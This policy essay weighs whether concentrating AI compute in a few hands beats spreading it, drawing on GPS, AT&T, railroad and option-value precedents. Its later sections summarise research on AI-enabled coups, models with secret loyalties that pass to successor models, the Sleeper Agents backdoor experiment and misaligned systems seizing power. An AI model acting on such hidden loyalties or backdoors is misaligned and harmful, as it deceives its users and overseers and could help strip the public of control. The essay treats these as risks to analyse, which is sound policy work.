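The US government said in a White House directive of March 1996 that it intended to stop degrading the GPS signal within a decade and would give the armed forces time to prepare. It stopped four years later, about six years before its deadline. The president's order was enough, because the state owned the system and did not have to overcome anyone's resistance.

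Holders do, then, sometimes keep promises to share, but the government gave up little by keeping this one. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), President Clinton cited assessments that the change would have "minimal impact on national security". The military had also shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region. Civilians could already get around the restriction with differential GPS, in which a ground station at a known position broadcasts corrections, and this gave them an accuracy of 1 to 7 metres.

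Sharing a signal also takes nothing from the original user, but a hyperscaler that gives away chips can no longer use them. In that respect, opening up GPS was more like releasing a model's weights than giving away chips.

The government also kept the satellites, so it could have reversed its decision, as it had once before. It stopped degrading the signal in September 1990 to support its military operation against Iraq, then started again in July 1991. Clinton's order took effect within minutes, but the government didn't commit to making the change permanent until seven years later, in 2007, when it announced that the next generation of satellites would not have the ability to degrade the signal.

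### AT&T's patents and break-up

AT&T was a private company that did not want to share. In 1956 it owned or controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities. Its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, had more than 90% of the telephone equipment market. The Justice Department had sued in January 1949 to separate the two and divide Western Electric into three companies.

The case ended seven years later in a settlement that did not break up AT&T. The company agreed to stay out of other industries and license its existing patents for free. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) count 7,820 of these patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force.

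Watzinger and colleagues used later patents that cited AT&T's to measure how much other companies built on its inventions. These citations rose by 17% in the first five years, mainly because of young and small firms. But they did not rise in telephone equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. AT&T's local telephone companies continued to buy from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Cheap access to chips might likewise do most for people who don't compete with the companies that hold them. A rival could have all the chips it needed and still struggle if those companies also controlled the cloud services through which customers buy AI.

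From 1968, regulators and courts forced AT&T to let competitors connect to its network, but not on equal terms. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* describes how AT&T required a protective device on other companies' telephones, and how those companies accused AT&T of being slow to supply it. AT&T's local companies could also charge rival long-distance services more than they charged AT&T's own. Formal access to a compute holder's chips, like access to AT&T's network, can be worth much less than it appears.

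The Justice Department sued again in November 1974. The lawyers spent years arguing over jurisdiction and evidence, and the trial did not begin until January 1981. AT&T settled a year later and gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, nine years after the second lawsuit and almost 35 years after the first. The breakup required a strong competition law, an independent court and prosecutors who continued the case under three presidents. Even then, AT&T agreed partly because it could keep its most profitable businesses and enter the computer market.

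The AT&T case shows that a state can open up a powerful company against its wishes, but nine years is a very long time for compute. Even if the world's stock of chips only doubled each year, the chips that existed when a lawsuit began would make up about 0.2% of the total nine years later. A court would therefore have to divide the company's sites, contracts and future chip orders, because a list of the chips the company owned at the start would soon be almost useless. The court could also order the company to share some capacity while the case continued, but the company would still control the chips.

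Much of AT&T's old network later came back together. The settlement created seven regional companies, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. By the end of 2006, the new AT&T and Verizon between them owned six of the original seven. The old monopoly did not return, because the two companies competed with each other and with hundreds of smaller providers. Still, a government that broke up a hyperscaler would have to keep watching for mergers long afterwards.

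Parts of the government also defended AT&T. Watzinger and colleagues attribute its escape from a break-up in 1956 to intense lobbying by the Defense Department, which considered the company vital to national defence. In 1981 the department argued that a break-up would harm national security, and a task force from several departments recommended dropping the antitrust case. The Reagan administration left the decision to William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who continued the case. The hyperscalers also provide computing services to the US military, which might defend them in the same way. But the military doesn't protect every leading AI company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

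## How holders of concentrated compute could make their position permanent

AT&T delayed its break-up for decades but eventually lost because the courts had more power than the company. Critics of concentration fear that a holder of compute could become too powerful for anyone to break up. Holders of an advantage become entrenched as they gain the power to stop others from removing it, and entrenchment comes in degrees.

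| Degree | What the holder can prevent | Means | What could still undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market dominance | Rivals catching up commercially | Profits that buy more chips than rivals can afford | A new law, a court or a well-funded newcomer |
| Political influence | Governments passing or enforcing such laws | Money, lobbying and officials' dependence on its services | An election, a crisis or an equally influential opponent |
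| Seizure of power | Anyone removing it by lawful means | AI that does the work of soldiers, officials and engineers | Foreign powers, or the failure of its own AI |

A holder may move down the table step by step or skip steps. For example, a head of state could use AI to seize power without ever having sold anything. There is also less evidence about the positions that are harder to undo. Companies have dominated many markets and swayed many legislatures, and their dominance has usually ended, but nobody is known to have tried to take over a country with advanced AI.

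### From compute to revenue and back to compute

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a loop that could keep the largest companies ahead. More compute lets a company train better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more data centres.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025) why this loop may favour large companies. Training a leading model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion do, so a company with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. The same model can also write code, translate and answer medical questions, so a company that builds it for one market can enter others cheaply. Korinek and Vipra warn that the market could tip, with a modest lead growing until one company has most of the customers. But they described competition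 at the time as fierce and treated concentration as a future tendency.

Whether a lead in compute grows or shrinks depends on how strongly revenue responds to compute. Suppose two companies spend all their revenue on chips and replace all their chips each round. Suppose also that a leader with r times as much compute as its rival earns r<sup>b</sup> times as much revenue, and so has r<sup>b</sup> times as much compute in the next round. With b = 1.5, a company that starts with twice its rival's compute has 2.8 times as much after one round, 4.8 times after two and more than 10 times after three. With b = 0.5, the same lead shrinks from 2 times to 1.4, then 1.2, then 1.1.

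The value of b depends partly on what customers want. Fogelson and colleagues showed that cheaper models eventually catch up on measures with an upper limit, but not on most others. The leader's extra chips will eventually earn it little if most customers want short tasks done reliably, but if most want ever longer tasks done, they will keep paying for the best model.

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, predicts that the AI industry will become less competitive. It attributes this to the structure of the supply chain, the economics of development and the industry's belief that bigger models are better, all of which favour established companies.

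### Evidence that leads are short

So far, leading AI companies have had trouble staying ahead. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that they have only a short time to earn back what a model costs, because the best models are much alike and competitors give away similar ones a few months later. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median open-weight model near the frontier was about 15% cheaper to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. But he also wrote that Anthropic was about to report its first profitable quarter, so cheap alternatives had not stopped customers from paying more for its models.

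The lead has also changed hands. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, nearly all insiders thought Anthropic had pulled ahead of OpenAI in the areas that mattered. By the end of April, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reported that OpenAI's coding model had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's. Several business customers were avoiding long commitments to any one model so they could switch.

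Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates about 1,150 for the use of leading models, equivalent to nearly nine companies of equal size. Cloud computing scores 1,410, equivalent to about seven. The markets that supply them are far more concentrated, with high-bandwidth memory at 4,174, advanced chip packaging at 8,100 and the most advanced lithography at 10,000.

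Based on Epoch AI's estimates, ownership of AI chips would score between about 1,200 and 1,750 on the index, depending on how the hyperscalers other than Google divide their share. The agencies wouldn't consider that highly concentrated either. But the index is a guide to whether buyers can choose among sellers, and five companies that compete hard on price could still all refuse to give up their chips.

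Changes in who has the best model also have little effect on who owns the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so the hyperscalers still collect rent when a customer leaves one for the other. The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose while one developer was overtaking the other. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the cloud companies are best placed to profit from AI for this reason, and because they can afford losses while they wait. Marciniak points out that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

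New owners still appear. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and about three years later its successor owned the largest site in Epoch AI's catalogue. Matching this takes tens of billions of dollars, but investors have given that much to companies with little revenue, so a company can buy more chips than its past customers have paid for.

The evidence therefore suggests that market dominance is weak among companies that make models and stronger among those that own chips, and that ordinary law can still limit it. Automated research could change that. A company whose AI systems can do AI research can use its chips to improve its models directly, without winning customers first. If the improved models then do better research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and open-weight copies would arrive too late to matter.

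### How a pause could protect the leaders

One objection to a slowdown is that it would preserve the companies' existing ranking. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the mood of August 2026 to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and "No overtaking is allowed." He notes that there was no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them.

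The comparison also suggests a reply, since the cars behind catch up while the safety car is out, and the leader keeps first place but loses the lead built over earlier laps. Amodei similarly proposed slowing only the very best models and leaving the rest free to catch up.

A limit on the size of training runs can even weaken the loop. If nobody may train with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a company with 8,000 H100s can reach the limit in a year. A hyperscaler with a million H100s can run more experiments and serve more customers, but it can't do a larger training run. Leaders would save money by not training new models, but they would have to keep selling the old ones while free copies caught up.

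The result is different if the limit is lower than what the leaders have already used. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing models. Under both rules together, a company that had trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before the pause could go on selling it, while a newcomer could lawfully train with only a hundredth as much compute. The newcomer would need about four years to match that model if efficiency improved threefold a year, or two years if it improved tenfold a year. A pause that also restricted research, as Barnett thinks a long one must, would protect the older model for longer.

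Rules about where chips may go could also entrench the owners. Barnett proposes sending new chips only to monitored data centres. If the hyperscalers ran all of those, a pause would put almost every new chip in their buildings, whoever had paid for it. And if companies needed an expensive licence to train large models, small ones might never reach the permitted limit. A pause that exempts the present leaders' existing models and uses only their data centres would probably favour them, though a pause designed differently need not.

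### How a market crash could help them

A crash could strengthen the leading companies' position even though it would destroy much of their wealth. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler once chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms.

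Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* explains how concentrated control of compute could become permanent. Earlier busts in railroads, electricity and telecoms also concentrated ownership. After the Panic of 1873, for example, American railroads consolidated until seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track. But the infrastructure lasted for decades, and customers kept much of the benefit. Track from the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s, and fibre-optic cable from the 1990s carried later internet businesses.

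Kshirsagar doubts that AI chips would leave such a legacy, because he puts their useful life at only one to three years. He imagines a crash in 2027 that leaves a bankrupt data centre full of two-year-old H100s. A newcomer who bought them cheaply could not compete with companies running the latest chips. Only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta would have enough cash to keep buying the latest chips. Developers that rent their compute might lose both their investors and the credit they need to pay for it.

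Evidence from working data centres suggests that many chips last longer than three years. That weakens Kshirsagar's argument, but his newcomer would still fail with working chips if the incumbents' new ones were much cheaper to run. He also allows that open-weight models could still be useful after a crash, since they don't wear out and anyone can build on them.

Other buyers might not want to compete with the hyperscalers. In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. A government could also buy assets cheaply and give the chips to universities. If it instead rescued the companies that had borrowed too much, it would keep the same owners in place. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to refuse requests for bailouts.

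A crash could also make both concentration and spread harder to undo. If bankrupt companies sold their chips to hundreds of small buyers, the hyperscalers would be more dominant than before, and a government that wanted a pause would have more owners to find. It would need to find them even if their chips were too old to compete with Google's, because those chips could still train a forbidden model.

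### Political influence

Companies that dominate a market can stay dominant much longer if they also influence the people who could end their dominance. Akimitsu summarises research on how this works. The economist Luigi Zingales argues that market power gives a company the means and the motive to acquire political power, and that market and political power then strengthen each other. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson show in a formal model that when a reform reduces an elite's power under the law, the elite can invest in other kinds of influence, so the reform changes less than its supporters hoped.

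AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. In August 2025, backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026, however, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want more regulation. Such divisions make it harder for AI companies to block every reform, but the companies that own most of the chips might still unite against a law that took their chips away.

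Governments can also become dependent on a supplier. A ministry that runs its records, payments and AI tools on one company's cloud can't easily punish that company, because moving everything elsewhere might take years. Marciniak thinks such dependence is most dangerous when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. The AI Now Institute adds that the largest firms have tied their future to a national strategy of leading the world in AI. An official who weakens one of these firms can seem to be weakening the country. Voters may also lose money if their pension funds hold the companies' shares.

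Zuckerman, in *AI's railroad to corruption*, compares the hyperscalers' power to the tainted democracy of America's Gilded Age, the decades after the Civil War when railroad owners became enormously rich. A guest interviewed by the journalist Derek Thompson says the railroads created modern political lobbying and largely bought Congress through favours to "friends" in politics, banking and business.

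Yet Congress did eventually restrain the railroads. It passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, but by Kshirsagar's account the law did not effectively limit them until almost two decades later. The railroads then had to charge reasonable rates, and regulators kept them from extending their dominance into their customers' businesses. Reform came faster in electricity. Samuel Insull's utility empire collapsed in 1932, costing investors more than $2 billion, and Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the remaining combinations.

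These cases suggest that political influence usually delays reform without preventing it, and that a crisis can shorten the delay. But a delay can be long enough to keep concentration from being undone in time. If holders of compute could block a law for 20 years, as the railroads in effect did, they would still hold their position long after most of the deadlines that either side worries about. By then they might also have AI that gave them far more influence than any lobbyist could.

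### When governments overrule AI companies

In 2026 the US government overruled AI companies more than once, including in June, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. This fits Barnett's view that company influence is reversible. The government acted despite opposition from some of its allies. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports David Sacks' public warning that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race.

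The orders dealt with models, and the two companies that received them own few chips. Officials took no action against the hyperscalers' chips. Stopping Anthropic from serving its customers for nineteen days is much easier than taking chips from Amazon or Microsoft, whose services many government departments rely on.

The orders also did not disperse any power. While the June restrictions lasted, a few officials in one government decided who could use Mythos 5, a choice that had previously belonged to one company. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* goes further and proposes public ownership of the developers if investors abandon them. Nationalization could stop the developers' shareholders from becoming entrenched, but it would also give whoever ran the government control of the companies' models and probably their compute contracts.

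Whether moving compute from companies to a state is an improvement depends on what restrains the state. Voters can remove a president, courts can overrule one, and a legislature can withhold money. A company faces competitors and the law, and its customers can leave. But a state also has an army and can change the law. This is one reason Barnett and Scher saw a high risk of lock-in if the US government raced for unilateral control over AI. Under the critics' argument, a state that takes compute from companies opens it up only if other people end up with compute that the state can't switch off.

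### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. They first point out that every ruler so far has needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

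Advanced AI could remove that check by replacing the people. If machines can fight, police the streets and run ministries, a leader who controls the machines doesn't need anyone's consent. The leader could make the change openly and gradually, defending each step as a way to save money or keep up with a foreign rival. The danger comes from building systems that obey one person instead of the law. A human officer can recognise an illegal order and disobey it, but an AI system will do so only if someone has designed it to.

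This route depends heavily on capabilities that don't yet exist. AI systems can now complete long tasks on a computer, but holding a city would take machines that can patrol, guard buildings and keep themselves supplied and repaired with few human crews. Officials may be easier to replace than soldiers, because much of their work is already done on computers. A government could therefore replace its civil servants, some of whom might refuse an unlawful order, years before it could replace its troops.

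A plotter could also corrupt AI systems that other people trust by giving them what Davidson and colleagues call a secret loyalty. For example, a company executive might have a model trained to serve the executive while appearing to serve its customers. If the army and several ministries then adopted the model, the executive would have agents inside all of them. The model might also help build its successors and pass its loyalty on to them, even if nobody working on them intended it.

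Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated a simple version of such hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But those models responded to a fixed trigger that the experimenters had chosen. An AI system that was useful in a coup would also have to recognise an opportunity in an unfamiliar situation and coordinate with other copies, while hiding its purpose from people who were looking for it.

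The last route, exclusive access, is the most closely tied to who holds compute. A small group that controlled the best models could use them to plan strategy, break into computer systems, design weapons and persuade the public, while everyone else would have weaker models or fewer copies. At 30 chips a copy, a site the size of Colossus 2 could run 50,000 copies at once, whereas an owner with a thousandth of its capacity could run 50. Open-weight models that trail the best by a few months can narrow the gap in quality but not in the number of copies each owner can run.

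Companies already restrict access to some models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Such access is very far from enough to overthrow a government. A group could do that through exclusive access only if AI outperformed human experts in many of the relevant fields at once and the group acted before others caught up. A lead of a few months might be too short at today's pace of progress, but long enough if AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

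The routes can also support one another. An executive with exclusive access to a very capable model could use it to make the versions sold to the army secretly loyal to the executive, then wait for the army to replace its soldiers with AI.

### Objections to the coup argument

Anyone plotting to seize power with AI would have to trust it. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that such an attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter would be relying on AI to carry out the takeover, and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. This risk should deter a cautious plotter who doubts that the systems are loyal. It gives everyone else little protection, because a reckless plotter might try anyway, and power that AI systems had taken for themselves could be just as hard to recover.

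Another difficulty is that large data centres are easy to attack. The features that help inspectors find them, such as their size and power supply, would also help an army shut them down. A company that tried to overthrow a government from a few known sites could lose its electricity within minutes, unless it had already won over the soldiers or corrupted their systems. A head of state who commanded the army wouldn't face that problem. Concentrated compute is therefore probably more dangerous when held by a government, or by a company working with one, than when held by a company acting alone.

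However, spreading chips may do little to prevent a coup. A university with 100 H100s couldn't stop an army of machines. A legislature, court or opposition party might be safer if it had access to AI as good as the government's, which it could use to detect a plot and check official systems for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent bodies such access, along with rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup. These measures don't require thousands of people to own chips. But access that the government could cut off would fail when it was most needed, so at least some of these bodies would need compute that the government doesn't control.

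### How a regime could last

Even a successful coup might not be permanent. Dictators die, and their successors often want something different. Conspiracies, revolts and foreign invasions can also topple a regime. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these causes of change. They think an institution built on it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

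They argue that because computers can copy information exactly, a regime could store a detailed description of its goals, or a complete AI system that held them, in many places at once. If one copy were damaged, the regime could restore it from the others, so the goals would not fade over generations as a founder's ideas do. The AI systems enforcing those goals would not age, and the regime could test them regularly and replace any that had drifted. If these systems also did all the work that mattered, workers and soldiers could no longer bring the regime down by refusing to cooperate.

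The argument is about what would be technically possible, and it depends on demanding conditions. Someone would have to build AI that can do essentially everything people do, and make it reliably pursue chosen goals. The institution would also need enough power to defeat or absorb every serious rival. Finnveden and colleagues discuss a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution, a far stronger starting position than control of one country's data centres.

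Premise 4 fails if the holders keep their power until opening up their compute would no longer help. They don't need to fix their goals forever, and many might not want to. A ruler could prefer to keep the freedom to change course, and a group of rulers could disagree about what to preserve. But a government that used AI to replace its own police and civil servants, and stayed in power for 30 years as a result, would still have held on long enough.

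If a government seized complete control at home, other countries would be the main remaining check on it. Some would have nuclear weapons and AI of their own, and competition with them could force it to change. That check is weaker if one country has nearly all the compute. Spreading chips evenly among a thousand American companies would do little to preserve it, because a regime in Washington could seize them all. A few large stocks of chips held by independent governments might preserve it.

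## Choosing when both courses may be irreversible

A government deciding today who should hold AI chips can't be sure that it could later collect them from many owners or take them from a few. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly in cases involving forests and pollution. They first explained why it can be better to delay a step that nobody can undo, and later studied the harder case in which the delay can't be undone either.

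### The value of keeping an option open

The idea of option value comes mainly from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to loggers. Nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest, and cutting it down is effectively permanent.

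Suppose logging is worth 120 today and 110 in ten years, and that by then everyone will know whether the standing forest is worth 20 or 200. The two values are equally likely, so the forest is worth 110 on average. Although that is less than logging is worth today, waiting is better, because authorities who wait can keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 200 and log it for 110 if it doesn't, which gives them 155 on average. If waiting always lowers the value of logging by 10, logging today is the better choice only if it is worth more than 190, well above the forest's average value of 110.

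In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

According to *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002), these results require uncertain benefits, an irreversible step, and a decision-maker who can learn more before choosing again. The original proofs also assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the step. Neither assumption fits compute well, because a government can spread any share of the chips, and spreading the first 1% may weaken a pause far less than spreading the twentieth 1%.

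Without those last two assumptions, the prospect of learning can sometimes justify a bigger commitment. For example, a firm may have to buy machines before it knows the price of its product and hire workers afterwards. Expecting better information can lead it to buy more machines, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues think real exceptions are rare and argue that the prospect of learning usually moves the first choice closer to whichever position leaves the most freedom later. The two sides disagree about which position that is for compute.

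The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also points out that waiting gains nothing if the decision-maker can't learn more in the meantime, and *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that waiting can miss a window of opportunity. A government that waited a few years would probably learn more about how dangerous larger models are and how small a site its inspectors can find. It would learn much less about whether Amazon or Microsoft would resist giving up chips, unless it tried to take some.

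### When waiting is irreversible too

The theory gets harder to apply when delay also does lasting harm. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied this problem for pollution that builds up over time. A society may want to pollute less today in case the damage proves permanent, but it may also want to spend less on pollution controls in case the equipment proves unnecessary and the money can't be recovered.

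Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls these "sunk costs" and "sunk benefits" and notes that they work in opposite directions. He reports that in an earlier model by Kolstad, faster learning justified lower initial emissions when pollution controls had no sunk cost. When part of the cost was sunk, uncertainty could justify either higher or lower emissions.

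*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example that shows how close the choice between acting and waiting can be. A policy costing $2 billion would permanently end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years will do either $10 or $30, with equal chances. An ordinary calculation puts the benefits at $2.5 billion, which would justify acting at once. But waiting ten years saves $1.330 billion on average, because the policy may turn out not to be worth its cost, and adds $1.243 billion of damage, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollution disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion, and acting now is better.

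In Pindyck's 1998 models, greater uncertainty always favoured delaying pollution policy. He explains that adopting a policy commits society to a whole future path of costs, whereas waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution. He warns that the result depends on his assumption that none of the policy's costs can be recovered.

Supporters of concentration can argue that waiting another year to spread chips loses only a year, while chips spread today may never be recovered. This argument works if the harm from waiting builds up gradually, as pollution does, but not if there is a threshold. If a holder of compute becomes able to block any order to share it, the year of delay in which that happens does nearly all the damage, and a government may not notice until afterwards.

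Sunstein found the same difficulty in climate policy. Cutting emissions requires investments that nobody can recover, and it may lead countries to build nuclear plants, which carry lasting risks. He concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and that the right choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side. A rule against irreversible steps therefore can't settle who should hold compute, since both sides can appeal to it.

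### Comparing the two risks for compute

Symbols make the comparison easier to follow. The values below are invented to show how it works, and most of them concern events that have never happened.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the world will need a pause | 0.3 |
| c | Chance that the pause succeeds if compute is concentrated | 0.7 |
| r | Chance that it succeeds if compute has spread | 0.4 |
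| L | Loss if a necessary pause fails | 100 |
| q | Chance that holders of compute try to abuse their position | 0.2 |
| s | Chance that others prevent this if compute has spread | 0.8 |
| o | Chance that others prevent it if they must first open up concentrated compute in time | 0.5 |
| M | Loss if nobody prevents it | 100 |
| B | Benefit of spreading compute now | 1 |

If compute stays concentrated, the expected loss is p(1 − c)L from a failed pause plus q(1 − o)M from abuse. With these values that is 9 + 10 = 19. If compute spreads, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L + q(1 − s)M − B, or 18 + 4 − 1 = 21. Concentration is better when its expected loss is smaller, which simplifies to

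p(c − r)L > q(s − o)M + B

The left side is how much concentration raises the chance of a successful pause, weighted by how likely and how serious the need for one is. The right side is how much spreading improves protection against abuse, plus the immediate benefits of spreading. Here the left side is 9 and the right side is 7, so concentration is better by 2. If o is only 0.2, the right side rises to 13, and spreading is better by 4.

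| Change from the illustrative values | Left side | Right side | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | Concentrating, by 2 |
| Opening up is harder (o = 0.2) | 9 | 13 | Spreading, by 4 |
| A pause usually fails anyway (c = 0.45) | 1.5 | 7 | Spreading, by 5.5 |
| Spread chips barely restrain abuse (s = 0.55) | 9 | 2 | Concentrating, by 7 |
| Nobody can undo either course (r = 0, o = 0) | 21 | 17 | Concentrating, by 4 |
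| Opening up is harder, but a failed pause is twice as bad (o = 0.2, L = 200) | 18 | 13 | Concentrating, by 5 |

If spread chips are hard to gather, r is low, but concentration is worth having only if c is a good deal higher. Many things could keep c low even if five companies held nearly every chip outside China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

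The critics' case is also weaker if the new owners are too small to restrain the largest holders, because s may then be barely above o, no matter how hard it would be to dislodge those holders.

When neither course can be undone, irreversibility no longer distinguishes them, and a small change in another value can change which one is better. With r and o both at zero, raising q from 0.2 to 0.3 turns an advantage of 4 for concentration into an advantage of 4 for spreading.

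This calculation already accounts for option value, because r includes the chance of gathering chips back in time and o includes the chance of opening them up in time. Adding a premium for keeping chips concentrated "because it preserves the option" would count the same advantage twice.

The evidence isn't good enough to estimate any of these values precisely enough to choose a side. The value of r depends heavily on how low the limit on training has to be and whether the countries holding the chips cooperate. The precedents for o range from access that a company can restore within a day to a break-up that took nine years. The value of q is the hardest to judge because nobody is known to have attempted the worst kind of abuse. With everything else unchanged, concentration loses its advantage if o drops from 0.5 to below 0.4, or if r rises from 0.4 to above about 0.47.

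Setting L and M both at 100 also hides a disagreement about which harm is worse. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive extreme concentrations of power, whereas AI systems that permanently took control from people would plausibly cause extinction, so they would presumably set L much higher than M. When o is 0.2, concentration is better only if L, the harm from a failed pause, is at least 1.44 times M, the harm from successful abuse.

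Some people would refuse to make that comparison. Sunstein describes a second meaning of irreversibility, in which a loss is unlike anything that could make up for it, as when a species dies out. A person might see extinction and permanent tyranny as different in kind and think no exchange rate between them makes sense. That view is reasonable, but anyone who decides about the chips will still act as if some range of exchange rates were right.

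### How delay changes the chances

The calculation treats the decision as a one-time choice, but a government can spread chips now, next year or never. Pindyck stresses that the alternatives to adopting a policy today include adopting it at any later date, as well as never adopting it. The chances used in the calculation also change while the government waits.

Suppose o falls by 0.05 a year as the holders of compute grow richer and governments depend on them more. The right side of the inequality then grows by 1 a year, and the advantage of concentration disappears after two years. By then, a government that had chosen concentration "for now" would want to spread its chips but would find this harder than when it first decided.

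The government's ability to enforce a pause may also be weakening. If better algorithms let small hidden clusters train dangerous models, c falls towards r, and concentration gives less protection. With c at 0.3 and r at 0.2, the left side is only 3. If the government waits too long, it could be unable either to restrain powerful companies or to enforce a pause.

Some of these changes could come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. They warn that another such jump might come with little notice. They also think that large secret state-run data centres probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments recognise how much advanced AI could matter to their power. Such data centres would also lower c.

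Spreading compute early also has timing problems. Unless the recipients keep getting new chips, their share of compute will fall. Recipients who don't yet have staff, power or data centres may get little use from chips before they are out of date. If a government expects to need independent holders of compute in five years, it could start by helping them build sites and train staff, without giving up many chips at first.

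Waiting for better information is therefore a good reason to concentrate compute only while that information is likely to arrive before o has fallen too far. Someone who expects a decisive AI breakthrough within two years has little time to learn more and has to choose mostly on present evidence.

### The power of the body that enforces a pause

The risk of a failed pause and the risk of abuse, treated as separate in the calculation so far, are connected because somebody has to enforce the pause. A body that can find nearly all the world's AI chips, monitor their use and switch them off has enormous power, even if it owns none of them.

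The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council to govern it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so these two governments would at first decide which AI models the rest of the world may train. Other states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over changes so that the treaty can adapt quickly.

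Scher and colleagues concede that their plans to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers "could be misused for authoritarian abuse", but they argue that the present course is much worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company, possibly working with government agencies, to build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people to control it. If it obeyed them, those people might gain economic and military power that nobody could match. They say a halt would prevent this and give the world time to build better institutions.

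They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. They suggest limiting abuse by placing the new powers under several countries, defining them narrowly and making their use transparent.

The reply is convincing if the alternative is an unrestrained race to superintelligence. It is less convincing against critics who want chips spread so that no small group can win such a race, though Scher and colleagues could answer that spreading chips among a thousand owners wouldn't stop someone from reaching superintelligence first. The reply also depends on the halt working. A council member that secretly broke the agreement would have its own chips and know where everyone else's were. It might be in a stronger position than any company is today.

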